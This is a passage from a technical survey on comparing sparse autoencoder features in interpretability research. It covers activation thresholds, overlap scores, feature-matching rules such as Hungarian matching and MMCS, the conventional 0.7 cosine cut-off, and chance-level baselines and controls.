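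These swaps happen among weak features, since the cut-off was only 6% to 15% of the largest encoder output on the same token. The strongest inactive feature was usually just below the cut-off, but being close was not enough for a feature to enter. On one pair of SAEs, Li predicted which features would enter, given how many did. Choosing the inactive features nearest the cut-off was right 43% of the time. Also using the predicted change in each feature's output raised this to 85%.

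When a feature enters the active set of a TopK SAE, its coefficient jumps from zero to roughly the cut-off. Li found that the coefficients of entering and leaving features typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as their encoder outputs. When the set changed, these features accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the whole coefficient change. On a pair of ReLU SAEs, some feature crossed zero in 69% of cases, but the crossings accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU coefficient reaches or leaves zero without a jump. Overlap between active sets counts both kinds of crossing the same way.

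Much of this turnover seems to come from the SAE rather than the language model. When Li decoded the entering and leaving features back into an activation, the resulting change was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the model's activation. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess.

Li also tested whether predicting the swaps helps to predict the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. Allowing features to enter and leave the active set cut the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.74 to 0.12. But when Li put those coefficients back into the model, the average error in the predicted preference was 0.285, compared with 0.146 when the active set was held fixed. Even predicting no effect gave a lower error, 0.237. This is one task on one pair of SAEs, but it is a reason not to read every swap as a change in what the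 model computes. Features just below the cut-off also matter when researchers compare SAEs trained from different seeds.

### A separate threshold for each feature

A fixed threshold works badly if features have very different scales, because one feature might never exceed a value that another exceeds almost every time it fires. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, an early comparison of features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2. Because the maximum coefficient varied widely between features, the researchers divided each coefficient by the feature's own maximum over 17.5 million tokens and counted the feature as active when it reached at least 20% of that maximum.

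Balcells and colleagues computed the Jaccard index and two one-sided scores from these firing sets. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier-layer feature's firings on which the later-layer feature also fires. Necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires. These are the precision and recall of the previous section, applied to tokens instead of features. Balcells and colleagues treat values close to 1 as approximate logical implications, so the threshold can affect which implication they find.

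For example, take two features with these coefficients on six tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier feature | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Later feature | 40 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Four rules give the following scores:

| Rule | Earlier fires on | Later fires on | Jaccard index | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 1–5 | 1–4, 6 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
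| Above 3.5 | 1, 2 | 1–3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| At least 10% of own maximum | 1–4 | 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| At least 20% of own maximum | 1–3 | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

With a fixed threshold of 3.5, the later feature fires whenever the earlier one does. With a threshold of 20% of the maximum, the earlier feature fires whenever the later one does. The Jaccard index is 0.67 in both cases, so it doesn't show this reversal. Balcells and colleagues used 10% instead of 20% for another analysis in the same paper, so "active" can have two meanings even within one study.

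Relative thresholds have their own weakness, because a single extreme token sets the maximum. If a new token activated the earlier feature at 20, the feature's 20% threshold would rise from 2 to 4, and token 3 would drop out of the firing set. Adding text to the corpus can raise the maximum but never lower it, so features with rare, very strong activations tend to lose firings as the corpus grows.

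*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) sets each feature's threshold at a chosen percentile of that feature's own activations. Percentiles are less sensitive to a single outlier, but they also make features more alike in how often they count as active, which hides real differences in frequency. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) instead uses one threshold for the whole SAE, the median of all its positive coefficients. About half of all activations remain, but a feature with small coefficients may lose all of its own. This threshold adjusts for differences in scale between SAEs, but not for the differences between features that motivated Balcells and colleagues' choice.

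### Studies that varied the cut-off

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares two fixed thresholds on images. The study used 10,000 images that a vision model classified correctly and an adversarial copy of each, changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. It also tested copies with random noise. The model classified 98% of the noisy copies correctly and none of the adversarial ones.

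Passing the activations through an SAE barely restored the model's accuracy on the adversarial copies. Accuracy reached 1% or 2% at three of the four layers tested and 11% at the last. The SAEs had evidently preserved most of what caused the errors, so it made sense to look for it in the features.

They then measured how many active features each copy shared with the clean image, using thresholds of 0.1 and 0.001, for both the token that summarises the image and the average over image patches. With patch averages and the lower threshold, several thousand of the SAE's 49,152 features were active on an image. Lowering the threshold also raises the Jaccard index expected by chance, which is about 0.05 for two random sets of 5,000 features from this dictionary, compared with 0.0005 for sets of 50.

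The study is exploratory and doesn't establish which threshold is better, but its noisy images are a useful control for that question. A good threshold should give lower overlap for the adversarial copies, which change the model's answer, than for the noisy copies, which mostly don't.

Shaheen and Mendelson varied *k*, the number of top features they kept from each text. Overlap within a domain changed across layers in the same way at every *k* they tried, and they chose *k* = 10 as a compromise between stable structure and noise.

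Karne varied the sparsity of the SAEs themselves by replacing those in the main study with others of the same width and a higher L0. The active sets became larger and noisier, but the ranking of script, wording and language stayed the same. In both studies the pattern was more robust than any single score, but neither result justifies comparing Jaccard indices computed at different thresholds.

### Keeping the strength of each feature

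An alternative is to drop the active/inactive distinction and compare the coefficients themselves. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are feature *i*'s coefficients on the two inputs, the weighted Jaccard index is

$$J_w=\frac{\sum_i\min(a_i,b_i)}{\sum_i\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

If every coefficient is 0 or 1, this is the ordinary Jaccard index. Another option is the cosine similarity of the two coefficient vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The table shows all three scores for inputs A and B from the start of this section, and for three altered versions.

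| Comparison | Jaccard index, above zero | Weighted Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Feature *c* falls from 0.05 to 0 on B | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| All coefficients on B double | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A new feature has a coefficient of 50 on both | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The main argument for graded scores is in the second row, where losing a barely active feature lowers the set-based index by a third and hardly changes the other two. The last row shows their main weakness, which is that a single strong feature present in both inputs can outweigh all the others. If that feature is strong on every text, unrelated texts will also score highly. Cosine is more affected by this than weighted Jaccard because it squares the coefficients when computing the lengths. Cosine also ignores differences in overall strength, which helps if one input merely produces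 larger activations throughout but hurts if the strength itself carries information.

Graded scores also depend on how the coefficients are scaled. A feature with a shorter decoder column needs larger coefficients to make the same contribution, so it gets more weight in the comparison. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore scales every decoder column to length one before comparing coefficients. Features whose coefficients are still large after this step dominate the score unless one also divides each feature's coefficients by their maximum.

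Graded scores don't remove the jump at a TopK cut-off either, because the coefficients themselves jump there. One could compare encoder outputs before the selection, but thousands of weak features that the SAE would have discarded might then contribute to the score.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) links features of vision SAEs into graphs, using either how often one feature fires when another does or a graded cosine. It reports that the first rule produced no graph for one type of SAE because its features too rarely fired together. Balcells and colleagues scored pairs of features in four ways. The Jaccard index, sufficiency and necessity use an activation threshold, while the correlation between the two features' coefficients over all tokens needs none. When they removed earlier features and measured the effect on later ones, the Jaccard index was the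 weakest guide to the size of the effect. Sufficiency and necessity did better, so the threshold can't fully explain the Jaccard index's weak result.

Graded coefficients can also show which features change consistently. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) subtract each feature's coefficient on an original prompt from its coefficient on each of several altered versions. They keep the features whose changes are large and usually in the same direction, and average the sizes of those changes. A feature that falls from 5 to 2 on every version would stand out, even though it stays active.

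Across 27 SAEs on eight language models, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper caused larger recurring changes than small edits to words or punctuation did. On new versions of the prompts, the selected features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features drawn at random from the same candidates. However, the method has several cut-offs of its own, including a minimum change and a minimum consistency. The sizes of the changes also depend on the SAE's scale, so Mei and Ma divide by each SAE's average before comparing SAEs.

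## Matching the features of two dictionaries

Two SAEs number their features differently, so comparing their dictionaries requires a score for how similar two features are and a rule for turning the scores into pairs. Papers often use one name for both, such as "Hungarian matching" or "mean maximum cosine similarity", although most scores work with most rules. The choice of score or rule can change which features count as shared.

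### Similarity scores

Four scores are common:

| Score | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | The two decoder directions | Only the weights, if both SAEs work on the same activation space |
| Encoder cosine | The two encoder rows | The same |
| Activation correlation | The two features' coefficients, token by token | A common corpus |
| Firing-set Jaccard index | The tokens on which each feature fires | A common corpus and an activation threshold |

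Decoder cosine does not measure when two features fire. Encoder cosine leaves out their biases, so two features with identical encoder rows may still fire on different numbers of tokens. Activation correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations, while the Jaccard index counts weak and strong ones equally. The two features in the six-token example of the previous section have a Jaccard index of 0.67 if every positive coefficient counts as an activation, but their correlation is 0.98 because their coefficients agree on the tokens where both are strong.

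The choice of score sometimes makes little difference. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares several ways of learning dictionaries for CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. It matches features across three seeds, first by decoder cosine and then by each feature's average activation on 50,000 images. The methods ranked in the same order both times on all three measures of consistency.

In other cases the choice of similarity score matters more. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* looks for features of a 4,096-wide SAE that have a match in each of five wider SAEs. For one text-embedding model, 72.6% of features passed when decoder directions had to match, and 59.7% when activations had to correlate. For a second model the figures were closer, at 69.4% and 66.4%. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) compares image features with text features in models like CLIP. Pairs that fire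 together more strongly tend to have closer directions, but the distances between directions don't cluster near zero. Matching by decoder cosine would therefore miss some pairs that matching by activation would find.

### Pairing rules

The nearest-neighbour rule matches each feature in dictionary A to the most similar feature in dictionary B, and several A features may match the same B feature. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity.

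*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses two more rules, which both begin by linking every pair of features that scores at or above a threshold. Maximum-cardinality matching then keeps as many links as possible without using any feature twice. Exclusive matching keeps only the links whose two features have no other link.

Suppose each dictionary has two features, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
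|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| A2 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the rules give six different results:

| Rule | Pairs formed | Matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, from A to B | A1–B1, A2–B1 | Both A features |
| Nearest neighbour, from B to A | B1–A1, B2–A1 | B1 only |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A1–B1 | A1 and B1 |
| Hungarian | A1–B2, A2–B1 | A2 and B1 |
| Maximum-cardinality | A1–B1 or A2–B1 | B1 and either A feature |
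| Exclusive | None | None |

Suppose A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.40 with B2, while A2 has a cosine of 0.88 with B1 and 0.30 with B2. The Hungarian algorithm selects A1–B2 and A2–B1 because their total is 1.28, against 1.20 for the alternative. Pairing B1 with A2 instead of A1 lowers the total by only 0.02, while pairing B2 with A1 instead of A2 raises it by 0.10. A1 thus becomes an orphan even though its cosine with B1 is 0.90. The two cosines with B2 determine this result, although both are too low to count as matches. Setting all cosines below 0.7 to zero before running the algorithm would reverse the choice, since the totals would then be 0.90 with A1–B1 and 0.88 with A2–B1.

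This kind of conflict requires some features within a dictionary to be similar. A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.90 and 0.88 with B1, so they can be at most 54 degrees apart, and their own cosine is at least 0.58. If all the features in each dictionary are far apart, the rules will produce different matches less often.

B1 is also an example of a hub, the nearest neighbour of many other items. The mutual rule matches a hub with at most one of these items and leaves the rest unmatched. *CHORUS* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain activity, uses a correction called CSLS to reduce this problem. CSLS doubles each pair's similarity and subtracts both items' average similarities to their nearest neighbours. If both features of the other dictionary count as neighbours, the corrected score is 0.26 for A1–B1 and 0.28 for A2–B1, so the mutual pair changes to A2–B1. The Hungarian result stays the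 same, because the correction doubles the total similarity of every full one-to-one match and subtracts the same amount from each.

*CHORUS* can measure what the mutual rule gains and loses because the correct pairs are known. In one stage of the method, Hungarian matching kept 200 pairs, of which 73% were correct. Mutual matching kept an average of 134, of which 78% were correct, so it lost more than a quarter of the correct pairs that Hungarian matching had kept. Researchers can't measure this trade-off in the same way for SAEs on real language models, because nobody has a list of the correct pairs.

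Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder cosines and once on encoder cosines, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They check both as a precaution, because training can make the decoder differ from the encoder even though it starts as the encoder's transpose.

This rule can reject a pair of very similar features. Suppose the encoder cosines in the example are 0.92 for A1–B1, 0.35 for A1–B2, 0.80 for A2–B1 and 0.40 for A2–B2. The encoder run then matches A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, because those cosines add up to 1.32, compared with 1.15 for the other two pairs. The decoder run still gives A1–B2 and A2–B1, so no feature counts as shared, even though A1 and B1 have a cosine of 0.90 in the decoder and 0.92 in the encoder.

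### MMCS, MCC, PW-MCC and match rate

Once the pairs are fixed, a study can average their similarities or count how many are high enough. Let *A* have *n_A* features with directions *aᵢ*, and *B* have *n_B* features with directions *bⱼ*. The mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) averages over nearest neighbours:

$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\cos(a_i,b_j)$$

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) averages over the best one-to-one match *M*, which pairs every feature of the narrower dictionary:

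$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{\min(n_A,n_B)}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}|\cos(a_i,b_j)|$$

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call the MCC of two learned dictionaries of equal width the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). With more than two training runs, they average it over all pairs.

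The match rate counts pairs instead of averaging them:

$$R_\tau(A\to B)=\frac{\text{number of }A\text{ features whose partner scores at least }\tau}{n_A}$$

In the two-by-two example, the MMCS is 0.89 from A to B and 0.65 from B to A, and the MCC is 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, the match rate with nearest neighbours is 100% from A to B and 50% from B to A. The match rate with Hungarian pairs is 50% in both directions.

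| Measure | Symmetric? | Widths | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMCS | No | Any | All pairwise cosines |
| MCC | Yes | Any | Pairwise cosines and the Hungarian algorithm |
| PW-MCC | Yes | Equal | Same as MCC |
| Match rate, nearest neighbour | No | Any | All pairwise cosines |
| Match rate, one-to-one | Only for equal widths | Any | Pairwise cosines and the Hungarian algorithm |

When two dictionaries have different widths, a one-to-one match leaves some features of the wider one unmatched. If the widths are 4,096 and 16,384, at least 12,288 features have no partner, so the wider dictionary's match rate cannot exceed 25%. The MCC can still be 1, because its denominator is the smaller width. Researchers who compare unequal dictionaries therefore need to state which width they used as the denominator.

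The absolute value in the MCC comes from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals, in which a component's sign is arbitrary. The sign matters in most SAEs because coefficients are never negative, so a feature can only add its direction, and a feature with the opposite direction does something different. The MCC would still score the two as a perfect match. Paulo and Belrose avoid this by keeping the sign.

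The work needed to compute all pairwise cosines grows with the square of the dictionary width, and the work for the Hungarian algorithm grows with its cube. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 features therefore takes 16 times as much work for the cosines and up to 64 times as much for the Hungarian algorithm. At 65,536 features, one PW-MCC computation took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core CPU. The full table of cosines at that width has 4.3 billion entries, which take up about 17 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A nearest-neighbour search can avoid storing the whole table by processing it in pieces and keeping only the best match found so far for each feature. Activation correlation and firing-set overlap also require running the model and both SAEs over a corpus.

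Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest neighbours for their main experiment with 96 SAEs partly because this takes less computation than one-to-one matching. They also wanted to score each feature by the share of the other SAEs in which it has a neighbour with a similarity of 0.7 or above. One-to-one matching makes such a score harder to interpret, because a feature can lose its closest match to another feature in its own dictionary.

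### How much the rule matters in practice

The two rules usually differ less than they do in the two-by-two example. Paulo and Belrose compared Hungarian pairs with nearest neighbours for two SAEs of width 32,768 on Pythia-160M. Most features had the same cosine under both rules, which suggests that the Hungarian algorithm had usually chosen the nearest neighbour. Where the nearest neighbour was closer than the Hungarian partner, it belonged to another pair, as B1 does in the example. The fraction of features counted as shared was nearly the same under both rules. When they varied the width, the number of active features and the training time, the average cosines under the two rules followed very similar trends, with the nearest-neighbour average slightly higher.

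A feature's nearest neighbour is at least as similar to it as the partner that the Hungarian algorithm assigns. With the same signed cosines and equal dictionary widths, the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is therefore never below the average from one-to-one matching. For the same reason, every feature whose Hungarian partner has a similarity of at least 0.7 also has a nearest neighbour that meets this threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced nearest neighbours with Hungarian matching and found an intersection over union of 0.978 between the two sets of matched features. Since the Hungarian set lies inside the nearest-neighbour set, the one-to-one rule must have dropped about 2% of the matched features.

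Even exclusive matching, which discards every match that has a competitor, can give nearly the same result as maximum-cardinality matching. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* compares SAEs of width 16,384 trained on different collections of text. Depending on the pair of collections, 26% to 59% of directions matched under the maximum-cardinality rule and 25% to 57% under the exclusive rule, so few features in these dictionaries can have had two candidates above the threshold.

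All of these comparisons are between SAEs of equal width for the same model. The rules should differ more when one dictionary has several close variants of a feature and the other has only one.

### The 0.7 threshold

The usual cut-off of 0.7 is a convention. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines of their matched pairs formed two groups, one high and one low. When the encoder and decoder runs agreed on a feature's partner, the average cosine was 0.72, and when they disagreed it was 0.33. They plotted the fraction of features that would count as shared at each threshold and chose 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* adopts their value.

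Gerasimov and colleagues instead credit *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which swaps groups of features between SAEs of different sizes according to their cosine similarity. Related work, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, gives a practical reason for having a cut-off. When features from a larger SAE are inserted into a smaller one, those that improve it tend to have a low maximum cosine similarity with the smaller SAE's features, and those that make it worse tend to have a high one. A cut-off that works well for choosing which features to insert may not work well for deciding whether two features are the same.

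Geometrically, a cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a match. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, where only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. The direction (0.71, 0.71) has a cosine of 0.71 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one feature can match two others that are perpendicular to each other. But unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely have a cosine near 0.7.

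Comparing feature descriptions is a partial check on the matches. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' automatically written explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. This supports a cut-off in the upper range, but the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 works better than 0.6 or 0.8.

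*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of matched pairs at different levels of cosine similarity. In one pair with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the first feature's description was about medical topics such as cancer, and the second's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair above 0.8, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

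Raising the threshold always lowers the match rate or leaves it unchanged, but it may affect some SAEs more than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible at every threshold tried, followed by JumpReLU SAEs and then TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which were nearly identical.

Ghosh and colleagues' results are less robust. They trained SAEs on up to 50 million tokens and matched each one to a reference SAE of the same design trained on 500 million. Like Paulo and Belrose, they counted a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder runs agreed and both cosines exceeded the threshold. The table gives the percentage of shared features for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

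| SAE and training tokens | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 25 million | 51.2 | 36.2 | 25.2 |
| BatchTopK, 25 million | 65.6 | 35.6 | 8.8 |
| ReLU, 50 million | 61.7 | 41.4 | 29.5 |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 72.8 | 49.5 | 18.2 |

With 50 million tokens, BatchTopK was 8 points ahead of ReLU at a threshold of 0.5 but 11 points behind at 0.7, so the ranking depended on the threshold. On Pythia-160M, ReLU was ahead at all three thresholds, so this reversal doesn't always occur with these two designs.

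### When a mean and a match rate disagree

Mean cosine and match rate can rank two comparisons differently. Suppose every matched pair of features in one comparison has a cosine of 0.68, while another comparison has half its pairs at 0.95 and half at 0.25. The first has the higher mean, 0.68 against 0.60, but its match rate at a threshold of 0.7 is zero, while the second's is 50%. The matched features are all moderately similar in the first comparison, whereas the second mixes very similar pairs with pairs that have little in common.

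The two measures are closely connected. If no cosine is negative, the mean equals the match rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$\text{mean cosine}=\int_0^1 R_\tau\,d\tau$$

A mean therefore depends on the whole curve of match rates across thresholds, while a single match rate is one point on that curve. The mean and the match rate can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders only if the dictionaries' curves cross, as they do for Qwen3-8B.

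Two dictionaries can have real similarities even when their match rate is very low. Ghosh and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B on just 5 million tokens and compared it with its reference SAE, which was trained on 500 million. Only 2.2% of features were shared at the 0.7 threshold. But the mean decoder cosine of the matched pairs was 0.454, and the encoder and decoder matching runs gave the same partner for 66.6% of features. Two thirds of the features thus had a recognisable counterpart, although very few had nearly the same direction. Agreement on the partner is weak evidence by itself because it requires only that the partner fit better than the alternatives, and the two runs also agreed on pairing the medical feature with the mathematical one.

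A high mean can hide failures in the same way. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, but between two such SAEs, about one in six matched pairs of features had a cosine below 0.58. A histogram of the matched cosines, or match rates at several thresholds, would show both the close matches and the failures. A mean also needs a reference point, which is why *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* gives every score next to that of random dictionaries on the same measure. For studies that intervene on features, Li suggests also reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the model's output.

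### From convergent learning to optimal transport

Researchers matched the parts of separately trained networks before SAEs became common. In the mid-2010s, researchers studying "convergent learning" paired the neurons of image networks by the correlation of their activations, both one-to-one and by letting several neurons share a partner. Ainsworth and colleagues later used the Hungarian algorithm to align whole networks, and Paulo and Belrose cite this as a precedent for their own method.

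MMCS was first used in SAE research to test whether a sparse autoencoder could recover known features. Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* applies it to an SAE trained on artificial activations built from such features. A follow-up by other researchers, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, uses the same measure. An MMCS of 0.65 in these tests means that true features have an average cosine similarity of 0.65 with their closest learned features. The asymmetry of MMCS is not a problem here because the goal is only to check whether the SAE has found each true feature.

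Braun and colleagues then applied MMCS to pairs of trained SAEs. Neither dictionary in such a pair is the ground truth, and it is harder to interpret several features in one dictionary matching the same feature in the other. Paulo and Belrose consider one-to-one matching more principled for this reason, though it made little difference to their results.

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, has since provided both a pairing rule and a similarity score. The pairing rule can divide a feature's weight among several partners. The Sinkhorn method does this by maximising total similarity plus a bonus for spreading out the weight. In the two-by-two example, with a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy of the weights, 40% of A1's weight goes to B1 and 60% to B2. This split shows that the two one-to-one matches are nearly tied, which the Hungarian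 algorithm's output does not show.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* tests Hungarian matching, Sinkhorn and two other methods for aligning SAEs trained separately on images and on text. All four did better at retrieving the right image or caption than a single SAE shared by images and text. The paper's main experiments use Hungarian matching, which gives each feature an explicit partner.

Optimal transport can be used to score a pair of features by the distance between them. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each feature by the 500 model activations on which it fires most strongly, and measures how far one feature's set must be moved to match the other's. This takes far more computation than a cosine, so the paper first picks, for each feature, the 25 candidates whose sets have the closest averages, and computes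 the full distance only for those.

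## Agreement expected by chance or from a shared start

Two dictionaries with nothing in common still score above zero on MMCS or PW-MCC, because a matching rule searches for similar pairs and finds some by chance. Two SAEs can also agree because they started training from the same weights. Neither kind of agreement is evidence that the SAEs learned the same features.

### The best of many random directions

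The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one in *d* dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√*d*. If we rotate the axes so that the fixed vector is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d*. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, the typical size is about 0.036.

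A dictionary of *F* features offers *F* chances at a high cosine. For large *d*, the cosine nearly follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, and the probability of exceeding *t* standard deviations is roughly e^(−*t*²/2). About *F* × e^(−*t*²/2) of the random directions therefore exceed that level. This number falls to one at *t* = √(2 ln *F*), so the best match has a cosine of about

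$$\max_j\cos(a,b_j)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

With 16,384 features, √(2 ln *F*) is 4.4, which gives 0.16 in 768 dimensions and 0.39 in 128. The formula runs slightly high because e^(−*t*²/2) overstates how often a normal variable is that large. A more exact calculation of the average best cosine gives these values:

| Width | 768 dimensions, formula | More exact | 128 dimensions, formula | More exact |
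|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 16,384 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 65,536 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The chance level depends much more on the dimension than on the dictionary's width. Making the dictionary 16 times as wide raises the chance level by only about 0.02 in 768 dimensions, while going from 768 to 128 dimensions more than doubles it.

These chance levels are for MMCS, and other measures need their own. One-to-one matching scores a little lower on random dictionaries, because several features can share a nearest neighbour but only one of them can be matched to it. Taking absolute values, as PW-MCC does, raises the score slightly, because a strongly negative cosine then also counts as a good match.

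If directions are spread evenly, chance produces almost no matches at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Even in 128 dimensions, two random directions reach 0.7 with a probability below one in 10¹⁹, and two dictionaries of 16,384 features have only about 270 million pairs. Chance agreement is a problem for averages and for low thresholds.

### When directions are not spread evenly

The derivation assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere. But activations often have a large mean, and directions computed from them can all point partly towards it. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) grouped activations with k-means, a standard clustering method, and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between two centres was 0.36 for layer 6 of Pythia-160M and 0.30 for DINOv2, a vision model. Subtracting the mean activation first brought both averages to about zero.

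Suppose every direction in two dictionaries is 0.6 times a common unit vector plus 0.8 times a random unit vector perpendicular to it. Any two directions then have an average cosine of 0.36. In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine expected by chance between a direction in one dictionary and 16,384 in the other rises from 0.14 to about 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.14, or 0.45.

Activations can also vary far more along some directions than others. If both dictionaries had directions only in the same 128 of the 768 dimensions, the chance level would be 0.34. A stricter control therefore draws random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew some random decoders evenly across all directions and others from a covariance-matched distribution. They used these decoders to start SAE training,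 not as a reference for matching scores.

### Reconstruction converges first

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that SAEs trained on a limited store of saved activations can appear converged by their reconstruction while their decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of the random level. If the random level is 0.14, that is a difference of about 0.002. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in activations and in function lagged behind. The study also treats scores for different pairs of runs as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but because these pairs share runs, error bars that assume ten independent measurements would be too narrow.

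Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* followed the same process in a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with 128-dimensional activations. The reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, but the MMCS between TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. The random level was therefore about 0.30, which is what roughly 2,000 random directions would give in 128 dimensions. Liu derived the random level from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines, and the predictions came within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

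Multiples of the random level are hard to compare across models. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu found that SAEs of every width tried reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random after enough training. That looks much better than 2.44, but the random level in 1,024 dimensions is only about 0.12 for 10,000 features, roughly the most that Liu's range of widths allows. The MMCS was therefore at most about 0.57, lower than in the small transformer. And two identical dictionaries in the small transformer would have scored only 3.3 times random. One way around this is to compute the share of the possible improvement over chance:

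$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{random level}}{1-\text{random level}}$$

This gives 0.61 for the small transformer and at most 0.51 for Pythia-410M.

Good reconstruction can come so early because it doesn't require particular directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the decoder or encoder fixed at random starting values, or with the decoder held close to them. These SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for full training. They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. This failure isn't inevitable, since a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. But nobody could have told from explained variance alone that the BatchTopK features were wrong.

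### Choosing a control

A random dictionary tests only for luck in the search for similar directions. Other explanations of a high score need other controls:

| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Width and dimension | Some of many random directions are bound to be close |
| Random dictionary with the activations' covariance | Also the shape of the activation cloud | Both dictionaries crowd into the same few dimensions |
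| Permuted matches | Both trained dictionaries, with partners reassigned at random | All features resemble each other somewhat |
| SAE on a randomly initialised network | The text, the architecture and SAE training | Agreement comes from the text or the untrained architecture |
| SAE on Gaussian data | SAE training | SAE training gives similar results even on noise |
| Random firing sets | How often each feature fires | Features fire together by coincidence |
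| The same two SAEs before training | The starting weights | Agreement was there from the start |

Permuting the matches gives too low a baseline for any measure that picks the best partner. Among random directions in 768 dimensions, reassigned partners have an average cosine of zero, while nearest neighbours average 0.14. Permutation is better suited to testing a second measure on pairs that are already fixed, such as the activation correlation of features paired by decoder cosine.

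### SAEs on random networks

Gerasimov and colleagues trained identical sets of SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a matching direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. In the trained network, a large share of features was stable over a wide range of cosine thresholds for a match. The stable share was much smaller in the random network, where unstable features dominated.

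The runs differed only in the SAE's starting weights and used the same activations in the same order. If the text or the shared order were enough to produce stable features, the random network should have produced many of them too. So the stable features in GPT-2 seem to depend on something the network learned, although this doesn't show that the network uses each of them.

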